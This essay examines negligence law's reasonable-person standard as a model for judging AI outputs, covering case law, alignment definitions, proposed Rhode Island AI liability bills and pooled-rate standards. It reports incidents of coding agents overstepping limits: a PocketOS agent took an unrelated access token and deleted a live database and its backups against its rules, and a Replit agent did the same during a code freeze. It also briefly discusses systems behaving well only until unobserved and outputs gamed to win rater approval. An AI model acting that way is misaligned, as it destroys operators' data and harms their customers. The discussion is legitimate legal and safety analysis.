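# The reasonable person standard in law as a model for idealized evaluators of AI conduct

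## How negligence law judges conduct by a hypothetical person

Negligence is the part of civil law that deals with harm done through carelessness. Someone hurt by a careless act can sue for compensation, and a court then decides whether the defendant took less care than people owe one another. English and American courts decide this by comparing the defendant with the reasonable person ("reasonable man" or "man of ordinary prudence" in older judgments). This hypothetical person's conduct in the same circumstances sets the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires. The reasonable person has recently attracted interest from researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They need a way to judge a system's conduct that does not depend on the opinion of a particular observer.

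The plaintiff, the person suing, must prove four elements of a negligence claim: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than the situation called for, the breach caused harm to the plaintiff, and the harm is of a kind that the law compensates. The reasonable person is the test for breach. Comparing the defendant with her does not settle whether the plaintiff's house burned down or where the fire came from, and a defendant who plainly caused a great deal of damage still wins if a reasonable person would have acted the same way. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a casebook for law students, advises them to look for a breach by identifying a precaution that the defendant could have taken but did not.

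### A haystack and a frost

The best-known early case is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which the Court of Common Pleas in London decided in January 1837. Menlove had built a hayrick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned and let to tenants. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire by itself. People warned Menlove about the rick for five weeks. He had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he replied that "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, but this may only have helped the fire. The rick caught fire, and the fire spread to his own barn and stables and then to the cottages, which it destroyed.

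The trial judge, Patteson, told the jury that Menlove had to use "such reasonable caution as a prudent man would have exercised". The jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should instead have considered whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, the lawyer said, he should not be held responsible for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence".

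The lawyer's argument was better than it sounds. He said that prudence varies with people's faculties, so nobody can tell what "ordinary" prudence is. He could quote Patteson himself, who had remarked in an earlier case that he never could understand a test of what ought to make a prudent man suspicious. That case concerned people who took bills of exchange, a kind of tradable debt. In that area of commercial law, the courts had recently been moving from a prudent man test to a test of honesty.

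All four judges refused the new trial. Chief Justice Tindal said the complaint about vagueness applied to Menlove's own test, which would give "no rule at all" because individual judgment is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". Juries had long managed to apply the standard of the prudent man's care in disputes over borrowed or entrusted goods. He also held that everyone has a duty to use their property so as not to injure other people's, and that Menlove had caused the fire as surely as if he had held a candle to the rick.

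Menlove was a poor test case for the honest but dim defendant, though. One judge took the remark about chancing it to show that the defendant was thinking of his insurance, and another thought the only good reason to disturb the verdict would be to increase the damages. A man who gambles after five weeks of warnings might well have failed even the test he was asking for. Earlier courts had already used the reasonable person standard, although later writers often credit the case with inventing it, and Tindal thought he was applying an old rule to new facts.

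Lawyers still quote the definition of negligence from Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks (1856), which CALI reprints. Baron Alderson defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, guided by the considerations that ordinarily regulate human affairs, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not do. The company's water mains and fire plugs had worked well for twenty-five years when the extraordinary frost of 1855 forced out the plug opposite Blyth's house and water flooded in. A jury found the company negligent, but the Court of Exchequer reversed the verdict because a reasonable man plans "with reference to the average circumstances of the temperature in ordinary years".

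Together, the two cases establish that people are negligent if their conduct falls below the standard, even if they honestly tried to meet it, but not merely because their conduct turned out badly. Modern jury instructions keep this test and usefully extend it to what a person should have noticed. Judges in Wisconsin tell jurors that a person is negligent if they do something "a reasonable person would recognize as creating an unreasonable risk", so jurors consider what the hypothetical person would have noticed as well as what she would have done.

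### The actor, the comparator and the fact-finder

Negligence law distinguishes three roles that everyday talk about "what a reasonable person would think" does not. The actor is the person whose conduct is being judged, here Menlove. The comparator is the reasonable person, whom the court imagines in the actor's place. In this case, that is a prudent farmer with the same rick, neighboring cottages and five weeks of warnings. The fact-finder is the jury, or a judge sitting without one, who decides whether the actor's conduct met the reasonable person standard.

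The jurors judge Menlove by comparing his conduct with that of a prudent farmer, who would have taken the rick down or stacked it properly to begin with. The farmer himself does not judge Menlove. The jurors need not be prudent themselves, so a juror who drives too fast can still find that a reasonable person would have slowed down.

It is tempting to think that a court could find out what the comparator would do by asking some sensible people. Lord Reed (2014), in *Healthcare at Home Ltd v The Common Services Agency*, a judgment of the UK Supreme Court, ruled this out. English lawyers traditionally seat the reasonable man on the omnibus to Clapham, an ordinary London suburb. Reed wrote that evidence from actual passengers about how they would have acted would be "beside the point", even if a party could prove that its witnesses were reasonable men. Witnesses may inform the court about the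 circumstances, such as how hay ferments. What the reasonable man would have done in those circumstances is for the court to say, since he is only a way of describing a legal standard. (Whether that standard follows what people commonly do or what they ought to do is a separate dispute among legal theorists.)

### Hypothetical people who do observe

In some other areas of law, the hypothetical person is a spectator. When someone complains that a judge appeared biased, British courts ask whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" who had considered the facts would see a real possibility of bias. The most detailed description of this observer is in the House of Lords' *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008). The appellant, a Palestinian asylum seeker, had lost before a judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose journal had printed fiercely pro-Israeli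 articles. Lord Hope described an observer who reserves judgment until she has understood both sides, is neither unduly suspicious nor complacent, and reads the text of an article as well as the headlines, though he conceded that many of us might struggle to meet this standard.

The court concluded that the observer would not think the judge biased, since nothing suggested that she shared the views in the journal. Lord Hope compared the judge's position to that of someone who regularly takes a newspaper. Lord Walker rejected the comparison and reached the same result "rather less readily", warning that an observer who put too much trust in the judicial oath would be drifting into complacency. Although the observer's traits had been carefully set out over a page, two experienced judges still disagreed about what a person with those traits would make of the facts.

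Advertising law also judges conduct by a hypothetical person, the reasonable consumer. Under a 1983 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive selling, asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances (FTC, 1983). A seller is not liable because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If the seller aims at a particular group, the test uses a reasonable member of that group. A claim to cure the terminally ill is judged by how it would affect an ordinary terminally ill reader, who may be especially open to exaggerated hope, while an advertisement to doctors is judged in light of what doctors know. If reasonable consumers could take an advertisement in two ways, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one.

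Real people's reactions count for more here. The commission will consider outside evidence of what consumers take an implied claim to mean, and it sometimes requires such evidence. The hypothetical person in Reed's case was also a reader, a "reasonably well-informed and normally diligent" company bidding for a public contract, but the court refused to let the reactions of actual bidders decide whether the bidding criteria were clear. The weight given to real reactions therefore probably doesn't follow just from using an observer test rather than a comparator test. Whoever writes a standard has to decide both whether the hypothetical person acts or observes and how far real people's answers count as evidence about that person.

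### Judging an AI system by its outputs

Alignment researchers disagree about what they want to align. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish two conceptions. Under the first, a language model is aligned if its observable behavior matches what its users or developers want. Under the second, a system is misaligned if it *optimizes for* undesirable effects in the world. Intent alignment, a notion that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, also concerns a system's aims, and requires that the system be trying to do what a given human wants it to do. Scientists still largely lack an understanding of what goals, if any, today's systems have, so current research deals only with behavior, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

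Taken to its conclusion, the outward view gives an output-based definition of alignment, under which a system is aligned if its outputs are acceptable to a specified evaluator, whatever goes on inside it. A system that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly still fails this definition, because the eventual bad act is also an output and the evaluator would reject it. But testing may not catch such a system beforehand, since acceptable outputs so far are weak evidence about outputs in situations nobody has tried.

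The harder problem is deciding who the evaluator is, because any actual person will sometimes judge badly. Two lawyers, trained to read court cases, accepted ones that ChatGPT had made up and cited them in a brief, and a judge in Manhattan fined them. Evaluators also disagree, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values conflict too much to supply a single target. Worse, AI systems can change the values by which people judge them, an effect he calls "performative target shift". Evaluation can fail more directly when a system learns from people's ratings, because an answer that only looks good to the rater earns the same reward as one that is good.

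One response is to define a better evaluator. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment (2024)*, a review of the field, lists "informed preferences" among the usual goals of alignment, meaning that the system does what a person would want it to do if they were rational and informed. The review notes that researchers must then apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences they actually observe. Specifying that correction produces an idealized evaluator, a hypothetical judge with stated traits and knowledge whose verdict would settle whether an output is acceptable. Courts have long used figures of roughly this kind.

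### "Would she have done it?" and "would she approve?"

The choice of which legal figure to borrow can change the verdict on an AI's conduct. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant says yes without checking. The answer happens to be right. A reasonable person in the assistant's place would have looked it up or sent the user to a pharmacist. Whether a reasonable person would *approve* of the answer depends on what she gets to see. She probably would if she saw only the text, which is clear and correct, but probably not if she also learned that the assistant was guessing.

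So the approval question needs a rule about what the evaluator knows, whereas the comparator inherits the actor's situation. That rule can easily give the evaluator too much information. An observer who knows about the frost of 1855 will think the Birmingham company's pipes inadequate. Großmann points to negligence law because it judges an act by what was knowable in advance, and he wants targets for AI fixed in advance too. In his example, an AI system invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later severely harmed society, a test based on consequences could label the original system misaligned, although nobody at the time could have objected to what it did.

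Asking whether a reasonable person would approve of an act does cover more cases than asking whether she would have done it. No human being could sort ten million photographs overnight, so it is unclear what a reasonable person "would have done" in that position, but she can still judge whether the result is acceptable. The two questions can also have different answers when both make sense. People approve of acts they would never perform themselves, such as giving away half their income. And since several courses of action are often reasonable, a comparator test has to allow anything a reasonable person *could* have done. A test that allowed only the one thing she would have done would fail much careful conduct.

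A system trained to win an observer's approval will learn what impresses her, including things that should not. The hypothetical prudent farmer cannot be swayed this way because he is never shown the system's output. This protection is limited, since a fact-finder still has to decide what the farmer would have done and can be fooled. But the fact-finder can at least compare the output with a definite alternative course of action.

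The legal observers are also a weaker precedent for general approval than they seem. Courts use them to answer narrow questions, such as whether there is a real possibility of bias or what an advertisement would lead a consumer to believe. They do not ask whether the fair-minded observer would approve of what the judge did. The closest precedent is probably the "right-thinking member of society" in defamation law, where a statement is defamatory if it would lower that member's opinion of the person it concerns. An evaluator who must simply approve or disapprove needs some further standard, and the word "reasonable" does not supply one on its own.

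### Rane's proposal

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, seems to be the first work in alignment research to state the idea directly. Legal scholars had already proposed replacing the reasonable person with a "reasonable robot". *The Reasonable Person in the Future* (2024), a chapter in a book-length history of the figure, discusses these proposals. The broader project of using legal rules, principles and methods to design AI systems has since become known as "legal alignment", in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) among other works.

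Rane observes that AI systems are moving into areas where human behavior has set the norm. Because society already governs that behavior largely by asking what is reasonable, she argues that researchers should make reasonable behavior an explicit goal and test models for it. She treats intelligence and reasonableness as separate qualities, since a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. Most AI research measures only intelligence. Error rates, for example, count mistakes but don't show whether they are the kind a person could understand, work around and repair.

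In contract cases, a court asks how a reasonable listener would have understood someone's words. When an employee threatened to leave unless he got another year's contract, and the company's president told him "go ahead, you're all right", the company had renewed the contract, whatever the president privately meant. Rane finds this promising for AI because the test doesn't depend on hidden intent, which is hard even to define for a set of numerical weights. She concludes from the case of Menlove's haystack that a known tendency to erratic behavior excuses neither a model nor the people responsible for it.

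In her most useful case, a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because a gasoline explosion was predictable, even though no one could have predicted the rat. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that its models sometimes behave strangely cannot defend itself by saying it didn't foresee the particular strange thing that happened. Otherwise, developers could use that excuse after almost any AI accident.

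Rane's proposal combines two legal roles into one standard of "reasonable behavior": the reasonable listener in contract cases and, in negligence cases, the reasonable person whose conduct is compared with the defendant's. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. For example, a chatbot might phrase a false statement so clearly that no listener could misread it, even though a careful person would not have made the statement.

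Rane acknowledges other limits to the standard. She would not apply it to systems that are valuable because they find solutions people would not, such as those that play Go or predict how proteins fold, so long as they stay confined to those tasks. Ideas of what is reasonable can be unjust, as when people thought it unreasonable for women to be lawyers, and ideas from one place may not fit another. A system built in the United States to spot poachers in drone footage of African parks may not account for farmers along the boundary, who often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock. People must be able to challenge a finding of reasonableness, so laypeople need explanations they can follow. For algorithms in policing and criminal justice, she wants the human standard to be only a lower bound, with further restrictions added.

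Rane also doubts that anyone can reduce reasonableness to a score. The Nevada Supreme Court once reversed a judge who had told jurors that "beyond a reasonable doubt" meant about seven and a half on a scale of ten, and Rane expects the study of reasonable AI behavior to be similarly qualitative, with help from cognitive and social science. This gives engineers a direction for research but no test to run. It also doesn't settle whose conduct is being judged. Rane writes of holding "an AI model and its human handlers" to the standard, but a model that gives reckless advice and a company that releases it without checking have done different things, and a careful person would face different choices in each position.

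## Choosing whose conduct is judged and whom it is compared with

When an AI system causes harm, a court could look for carelessness in the developer's precautions or in what the system itself did. Negligence law currently examines only people, since nobody can sue a program. But evaluating an AI system's outputs requires examining the system's own conduct. A careful developer can release a system that then does something reckless, so the verdict can depend on whose conduct is judged.

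### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's entire live database in about nine seconds. The agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

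The agent had a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a login problem, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a key that would let it do so. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. Crane did not know that the token also gave permission to delete anything PocketOS stored with Railway, its hosting company. The agent sent one command to delete the volume, which held both the live data and the backups, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

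The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have a separate disaster backup, and it restored the data within thirty minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

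Suppose a freelance engineer had been given the agent's task and instructions, including the rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. If she took a key from an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume without being asked to and without checking what was on it, she would be negligent on almost any view. A careful engineer would have looked up the volume or asked Crane. The negligent engineer might rightly complain that a decent hosting platform would have made her confirm the deletion, but this wouldn't excuse her guess.

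When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Crane treats this as a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can write a plausible confession to almost anything, but the command alone is enough to support the verdict.

To show that Anthropic itself was careless, a plaintiff would have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the deletion. The danger was foreseeable. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. But a developer can know about a fault and still have no reliable way to remove it. The public accounts don't show that Anthropic skipped a test or training method that other developers use. On these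 facts, Anthropic may have trained the model with reasonable care even though the agent acted carelessly.

There were many other candidates for blame. Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, whose earlier failures he listed at length, and put off discussing the model's maker. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with an all-powerful token, though he also changed the system so that such deletions now take effect after a delay. Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane himself. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

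### Looking for a careless human

Some lawyers think courts should resist that last description. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that work on AI safety focuses on the technology and overlooks the workers who design, test and maintain it. He favors negligence law because it directs scrutiny at them. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that when companies had said a system slipped out of control, the audit trails showed it doing what people had told it to. PocketOS fits this only in part because, as Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it.

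*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that existing law can deal with most harm from AI, because manufacturers are already liable for defects and users for careless use. As a cautionary example, it describes how courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to early elevators, until nervous legislatures added detailed statutes, including a New York law requiring employers to provide seats for women operators. The article concedes that some AI accidents are harder to handle. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, investigators may be unable to trace the swerve to a coding choice, the training data or an interaction between parts. Even then, one option is to leave the law unchanged, since it has never compensated everyone hurt in a car accident.

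That is a coherent answer to who should pay. But it doesn't establish whether the swerve was reasonable, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether the car is fit for the road.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a compromise in which courts study the system's conduct as evidence of human fault. Courts would treat the goals a system visibly pursues as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. They would then trace how the developer, the companies that adapted the system and the user each contributed, and divide the blame among them. The AI system would have no legal standing of its own. In the PocketOS case, a court using this method would probably look closely at the rule against destructive commands. The rule existed only as text that the model was supposed to follow, with no mechanism to enforce it, which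 counts against the people who relied on it.

### The human-conduct test in Rhode Island

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects that courts looking for a careless human will too often find none. Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil*, told a Rhode Island House committee that courts ask narrow questions about negligence. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether his trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a smaller car. In AI cases, he expects them to ask whether the developer left out a well-established safety technique, but not whether it should have released the system at all. If the established techniques are inadequate, a developer can use all of them and still not be liable when its system injures people.

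He thinks product liability law does not fill the gap. It applies only to commercial sellers of products, so it would miss systems that companies give away or provide as a service, and its test for a defective design works much like negligence anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly doubts whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot remove the danger to third parties.

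Weil was speaking for H5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Its lead sponsor, Representative Lauren Carson, introduced a revised version the next year as H8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). Both bills contain a human-conduct test, under which the developer is liable if its AI system injures someone through conduct that would amount to negligence, a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud) "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". Both exclude defamation.

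The plaintiff still has to prove that the system caused the injury, but nothing about the developer's precautions. Developers are liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", which lawyers call strict liability. A developer would pay only for injuries where its system behaved worse than the law allows a person to behave, so the bills are less harsh than the phrase suggests. The closest familiar rule makes an employer pay for an employee's carelessness at work, however carefully the employer hired and trained her.

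A court can mostly judge negligence by conduct alone, but intentional torts also require a mental state, such as the intention to deceive in fraud. Under the bills, if a person who did what the system did, in similar circumstances, would have had the necessary mental state, the court presumes that the system had it too. Suppose an AI sales agent invents a safety certificate to close a deal. A salesman who did that would be trying to deceive the buyer, so the court would presume that the agent was too. The developer may offer evidence against the presumption, but may not argue as a defense that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

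The main differences between the two versions concern who is covered and how a developer can escape.

| | H5224 (2025) | H8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some models derived from them | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | People who were not using the system | Anyone the system injures |
| When another party's role frees the developer | A user or intermediary intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | A user or intermediary intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
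| What the defenses defeat | Strict liability only | All liability, including under existing law |

An intermediary here is a company that fine-tuned the model (trained it further on extra data), scaffolded it (built software around it so that it could act) or otherwise modified it. Cursor is one. In the PocketOS case, Crane's company was the user and could claim nothing under the 2025 bill. The rental firms were not users, so they might have had a claim, if the model was large enough to be covered and a court accepted lost bookings as the right kind of harm. (American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases.)

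But Anthropic would avoid liability if Cursor could reasonably have anticipated the agent's conduct, and after the Replit deletion, Cursor surely could have. This is a serious flaw in the 2025 wording, because the better known a kind of misbehavior becomes, the less the developer has to pay for it.

The 2026 wording fixes this, because the developer no longer escapes liability when a user knows that agents sometimes misbehave and takes sensible precautions. It is also closer to how the sponsors had described the earlier bill. A press release from the Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), said that developers would escape liability only if the user had acted intentionally or negligently, or if the system had met the human standard of care. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate version, wanted to settle who is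 responsible when a system "does something harmful that the user never intended". Representative Carson wanted a minimum standard in place before self-driving cars and other AI systems spread further.

Under the new wording, the outcome of a trial over PocketOS would depend on whether Crane was careless to leave a token in a file, or Cursor was careless to rely on written instructions. If either's carelessness caused the deletion, the bill would give the rental firms no claim against Anthropic, and they would have to sue the careless party under ordinary law. Courts in negligence cases often divide responsibility among several careless parties, but this clause would not allow that.

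Both bills also give developers two defenses. The developer can show that its system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function, so a court would compare a medical system with doctors rather than with any sane adult. (New York legislators have put a related comparison into a bill on professional advice from chatbots.) Or the developer can show a "capabilities failure", in which the system fell short of what its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it. Suppose a rescue team uses AI to search drone photographs for a lost hiker, and the system misses him in a picture so blurred that a careful human searcher would have missed him too. The developer would owe nothing, even if the team had expected the system to find him.

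These defenses add little in the 2025 bill, since a system that acted like a careful human has usually passed the human-conduct test already. They are much stronger in the 2026 bill, H8052, where they are "absolute" and also block claims under existing law. If a developer skipped its safety tests and its medical system then missed a tumor that most competent doctors would have missed, the patient could at least argue today that proper testing would have caught the fault. Under H8052, the developer could defeat that claim by showing that the system had done as well as a competent doctor. In such cases the bill would protect careless developers, although it is meant to make even careful ones liable for their systems' misconduct.

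The 2026 text also leaves it unclear which systems its defenses cover. They apply to a "covered model", but the sponsors deleted the definition they had given that term in 2025.

Neither bill got out of committee. The House Judiciary Committee held the first for further study on February 11, 2025, the day Weil testified (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and the second on March 26, 2026 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists the AI injury bill among those that failed that session. The legislature did pass narrower laws, including one on AI companions and one on AI in mental health treatment.

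### What industry objected to

TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, opposed both versions. TechNet (2025) called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and likely to become outdated. It also complained that the bill did not define "user", leaving it unclear whether the word covered a business that deploys a model for its own customers. After the sponsors dropped the threshold, TechNet (2026) complained that the definition of "developer" was too broad. Both complaints are fair. Without a threshold, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model would face the same rule as Anthropic.

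TechNet's case is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers cannot supervise what strangers build. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued more generally that whoever controls a step in an AI system's development should be responsible for that step, and that the original developer often has little idea how others are using its model. This principle is sensible but limited, because control over an agent is usually divided. Crane controlled where he left the token, Railway controlled the delete command, and Anthropic had the most control over how readily its model acts on a guess.

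TechNet's claim that strict liability "removes the incentive" to invest in safety is much weaker. A developer that has to pay whenever its system acts carelessly saves money by preventing careless acts. Under a negligence rule, the developer saves nothing by taking more care than a court would require. Weil's argument depends on this difference.

TechNet objected that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose, and that pretending otherwise creates an "unworkable legal fiction". The presumption doesn't require AI systems to have mental states, because the court considers only what their outward conduct would indicate in a person. But the same conduct can have different causes in people and in machines. A lawyer who writes down a court case that never existed is almost certainly lying, whereas a language model that does so may simply have produced text that resembles a citation. A court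 that applied the presumption would start by assuming fraud, and the developer would have to argue that the model had made an error.

TechNet also said that no human standard of care exists for a general-purpose model. But such a model does particular jobs, and many of them have familiar standards. Engineers, for example, know how to treat a live database. The objection is stronger for work that no person could do, or that machines do so much better than people that a human standard would be too low.

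### Comparing AI with humans, with other AI, or with both

*Reasonable Robots* (Abbott 2020) had already proposed judging what an AI system does instead of how its maker designed it, though Abbott wanted the opposite result from Weil. Whether such a test is lenient depends on the rule it replaces. Abbott thought the law already made suppliers strictly liable for harm caused by their machines, so a negligence test would reduce their liability and encourage people to adopt machines that are safer than humans. Weil thinks developers now face little more than negligence liability, and uses a similar test to increase it.

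Abbott also expected that courts would eventually hold people to the standard of machines. That raises the question of why courts should judge a machine by a human standard until then, if better machines exist.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) was an early proposal to compare AI systems with one another. It proposed that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary AI systems should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. An evaluator would not need to know what a system believes or trace who was harmed, and the standard would rise as systems improved. The weakness is that similar systems make similar mistakes. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because it had learned from people who repeat it. If every system of the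 period had learned the same superstition, comparing them with one another would excuse them all. The word "should" in the definition gives an evaluator some room to demand more than other systems achieve, but the evaluator would then need another source for the standard.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) rejects comparing an algorithm only with ordinary people or only with other algorithms. He argues that ordinary people set too low a bar for tasks at which AI can and should do better, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare with one another. He would instead treat an algorithm as negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct.

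Suppose people drive 90 million miles in a year and have 4 crashes per million miles, while an AI system drives 10 million miles and has 3 per million. The people have 360 crashes and the system has 30, for a pooled rate of 3.9 per million miles. The system passes because its rate of 3 is lower than the pooled rate.

Some years later, people drive only 10 million miles, still at 4 crashes per million miles. System A drives 80 million miles at 1 crash per million, and system B drives 10 million at 2. The total is now 40 + 80 + 20 = 140 crashes, and the pooled rate has fallen to 1.4 per million. System B fails, although it has half the crash rate of human drivers.

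Diamantis counts this rising standard as an advantage, and in one way it is, because the standard would become stricter as AI improved without any official having to pick a number. He also claims that the rule encourages firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall, but system B is a counterexample. If people would otherwise have driven B's 10 million miles, they would have had 40 crashes where B had 20. Releasing B therefore prevents 20 crashes, yet B is negligent under the rule.

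A system can also pass while making the roads less safe. Suppose the AI system in the first example took over its 10 million miles from an older system that had only 1 crash per million miles. Total crashes would rise from 370 to 390, but the AI system would still pass. Whether a release makes the roads safer depends on whose driving it replaces, which the pooled rate doesn't show.

A little algebra brings out a deeper problem. Let a system drive a share *s* of all miles with crash rate *r*, and let everyone else have an average rate of *q*. The pooled rate is *sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*. The system fails if

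*r* > *sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*,

and as long as *s* is less than 1, this simplifies to *r* > *q*. So the pooling makes no difference to whether a system passes. It passes if it does at least as well as the average of everyone else.

When a system drives every mile, its own crash rate is the pooled rate, so it can never exceed that rate and would pass at 1 crash per million miles or at 50. The rule is weak even before that point. If a system drives 99 million miles at 3.9 crashes per million, and the few remaining human drivers cover 1 million miles at 4, the system passes, even if its maker could cheaply have brought the rate down to 1. The comparison protects the public only while there are enough competitors, and they are good enough, to make the average a meaningful standard.

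This matters beyond cars. If one company's model came to answer most of the world's medical questions, a test that compared it with current practice would mostly compare it with itself. A standard for a dominant system needs a fixed benchmark outside current practice, such as a historical human rate, a defined hypothetical person or an estimate of what its developer could have achieved.

### Whether a rate can judge a single act

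Many people will find one consequence of Diamantis's rule hard to accept. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he agreed that there would be no liability if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone but its overall record beat the baseline. If the record was worse, the company would be liable for the accidents the car caused, apparently even those in which a careful driver could have done no better.

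Under ordinary negligence law, liability depends on the particular act rather than the person's overall record. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient is liable even if her results are the best in the country, and poor results elsewhere do not make her liable for an operation she performed properly. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) similarly argues that English law does not oblige people to use an AI device and follow its advice merely because it is statistically better than human judgment.

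The disagreement is about the purpose of a standard. Diamantis says in the interview that a negligence standard should "make us safer overall", and for that purpose it is reasonable to count crashes and ignore the details of each one. A company that has halved road deaths has done something valuable, and liability for each remaining death might discourage it. But the family of someone killed by a car wants to know whether that car did something wrong, and they cannot learn that from an average. It would also be odd to tell them that the same swerve was negligent in one company's car but acceptable in another's because the second company's cars do better on highways.

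A rate suits the developer's decision to release a system, because that one decision has millions of consequences, which the developer can know only as frequencies. A rate of one serious error per million tasks may justify a release, even though each of those errors is careless. For driving, states already collect much of the data needed to make this judgment, and regulators of self-driving cars have also tried benchmarks based on a defined careful driver. For most other work, nobody has these data. To apply the pooled rule to PocketOS, a court would need to decide which tasks are comparable and find out how often human engineers and coding agents delete live databases per thousand of those tasks.

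An evaluator of individual outputs needs a comparator that can be placed in the same situation, such as the careful engineer. A fact-finder can imagine her knowing about the login problem, the token and the rule against destructive commands, and conclude that she would have stopped to ask. Her usefulness depends on what "reasonable" means. If engineers in a hurry commonly use whatever key they find, the fact-finder has to decide whether a reasonable engineer would do the same or do what engineers ought to do.

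## Whether reasonable means what people do or what they should do

Legal theorists give three main answers. On the descriptive reading, "reasonable" means what people commonly do or expect, so if most engineers in a hurry use whatever key they find, a reasonable engineer may too. On the normative reading, it means what people ought to do, so an engineer can't defend a shortcut by showing that it is common. On the hybrid reading, it combines the two, so a reasonable engineer is more careful than most engineers but less careful than a perfect one. Most theorists today hold some version of the normative reading, but experiments on how people use the word mostly favor the hybrid reading.

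### Common conduct as the standard

Theorists often trace the descriptive reading to the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that "a certain average of conduct" is necessary to the general welfare. But Holmes also called his hypothetical figure "the ideal average prudent man", which suggests someone better than average. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, thinks Holmes's view was closer to the hybrid reading.

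Baker and Parameswaran (2023) make a better, economic case for a common standard in *Reasonableness*. They consider a motorist and a pedestrian who have never met. Suppose the likelihood of an accident depends only on the less careful of the two. If the motorist takes eight units of care and the pedestrian takes four, the road is only as safe as if both had taken four, and the motorist has wasted half his effort. He can't match her level of care because he doesn't know how hard she finds it to be careful. But if a court holds nearly everyone to one level, strangers can expect that level from each other. In the model, the court should do this even if it knows how hard it is for each person to be careful, because the two strangers still don't know this about each other.

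This is a good argument for a shared standard, but not for basing that standard on common conduct. When the two people's efforts depend on each other strongly enough, the model's standard is the level of care that would be best for someone with an average cost of care. A court applying this standard would still require motorists to slow down if all of them drove too fast.

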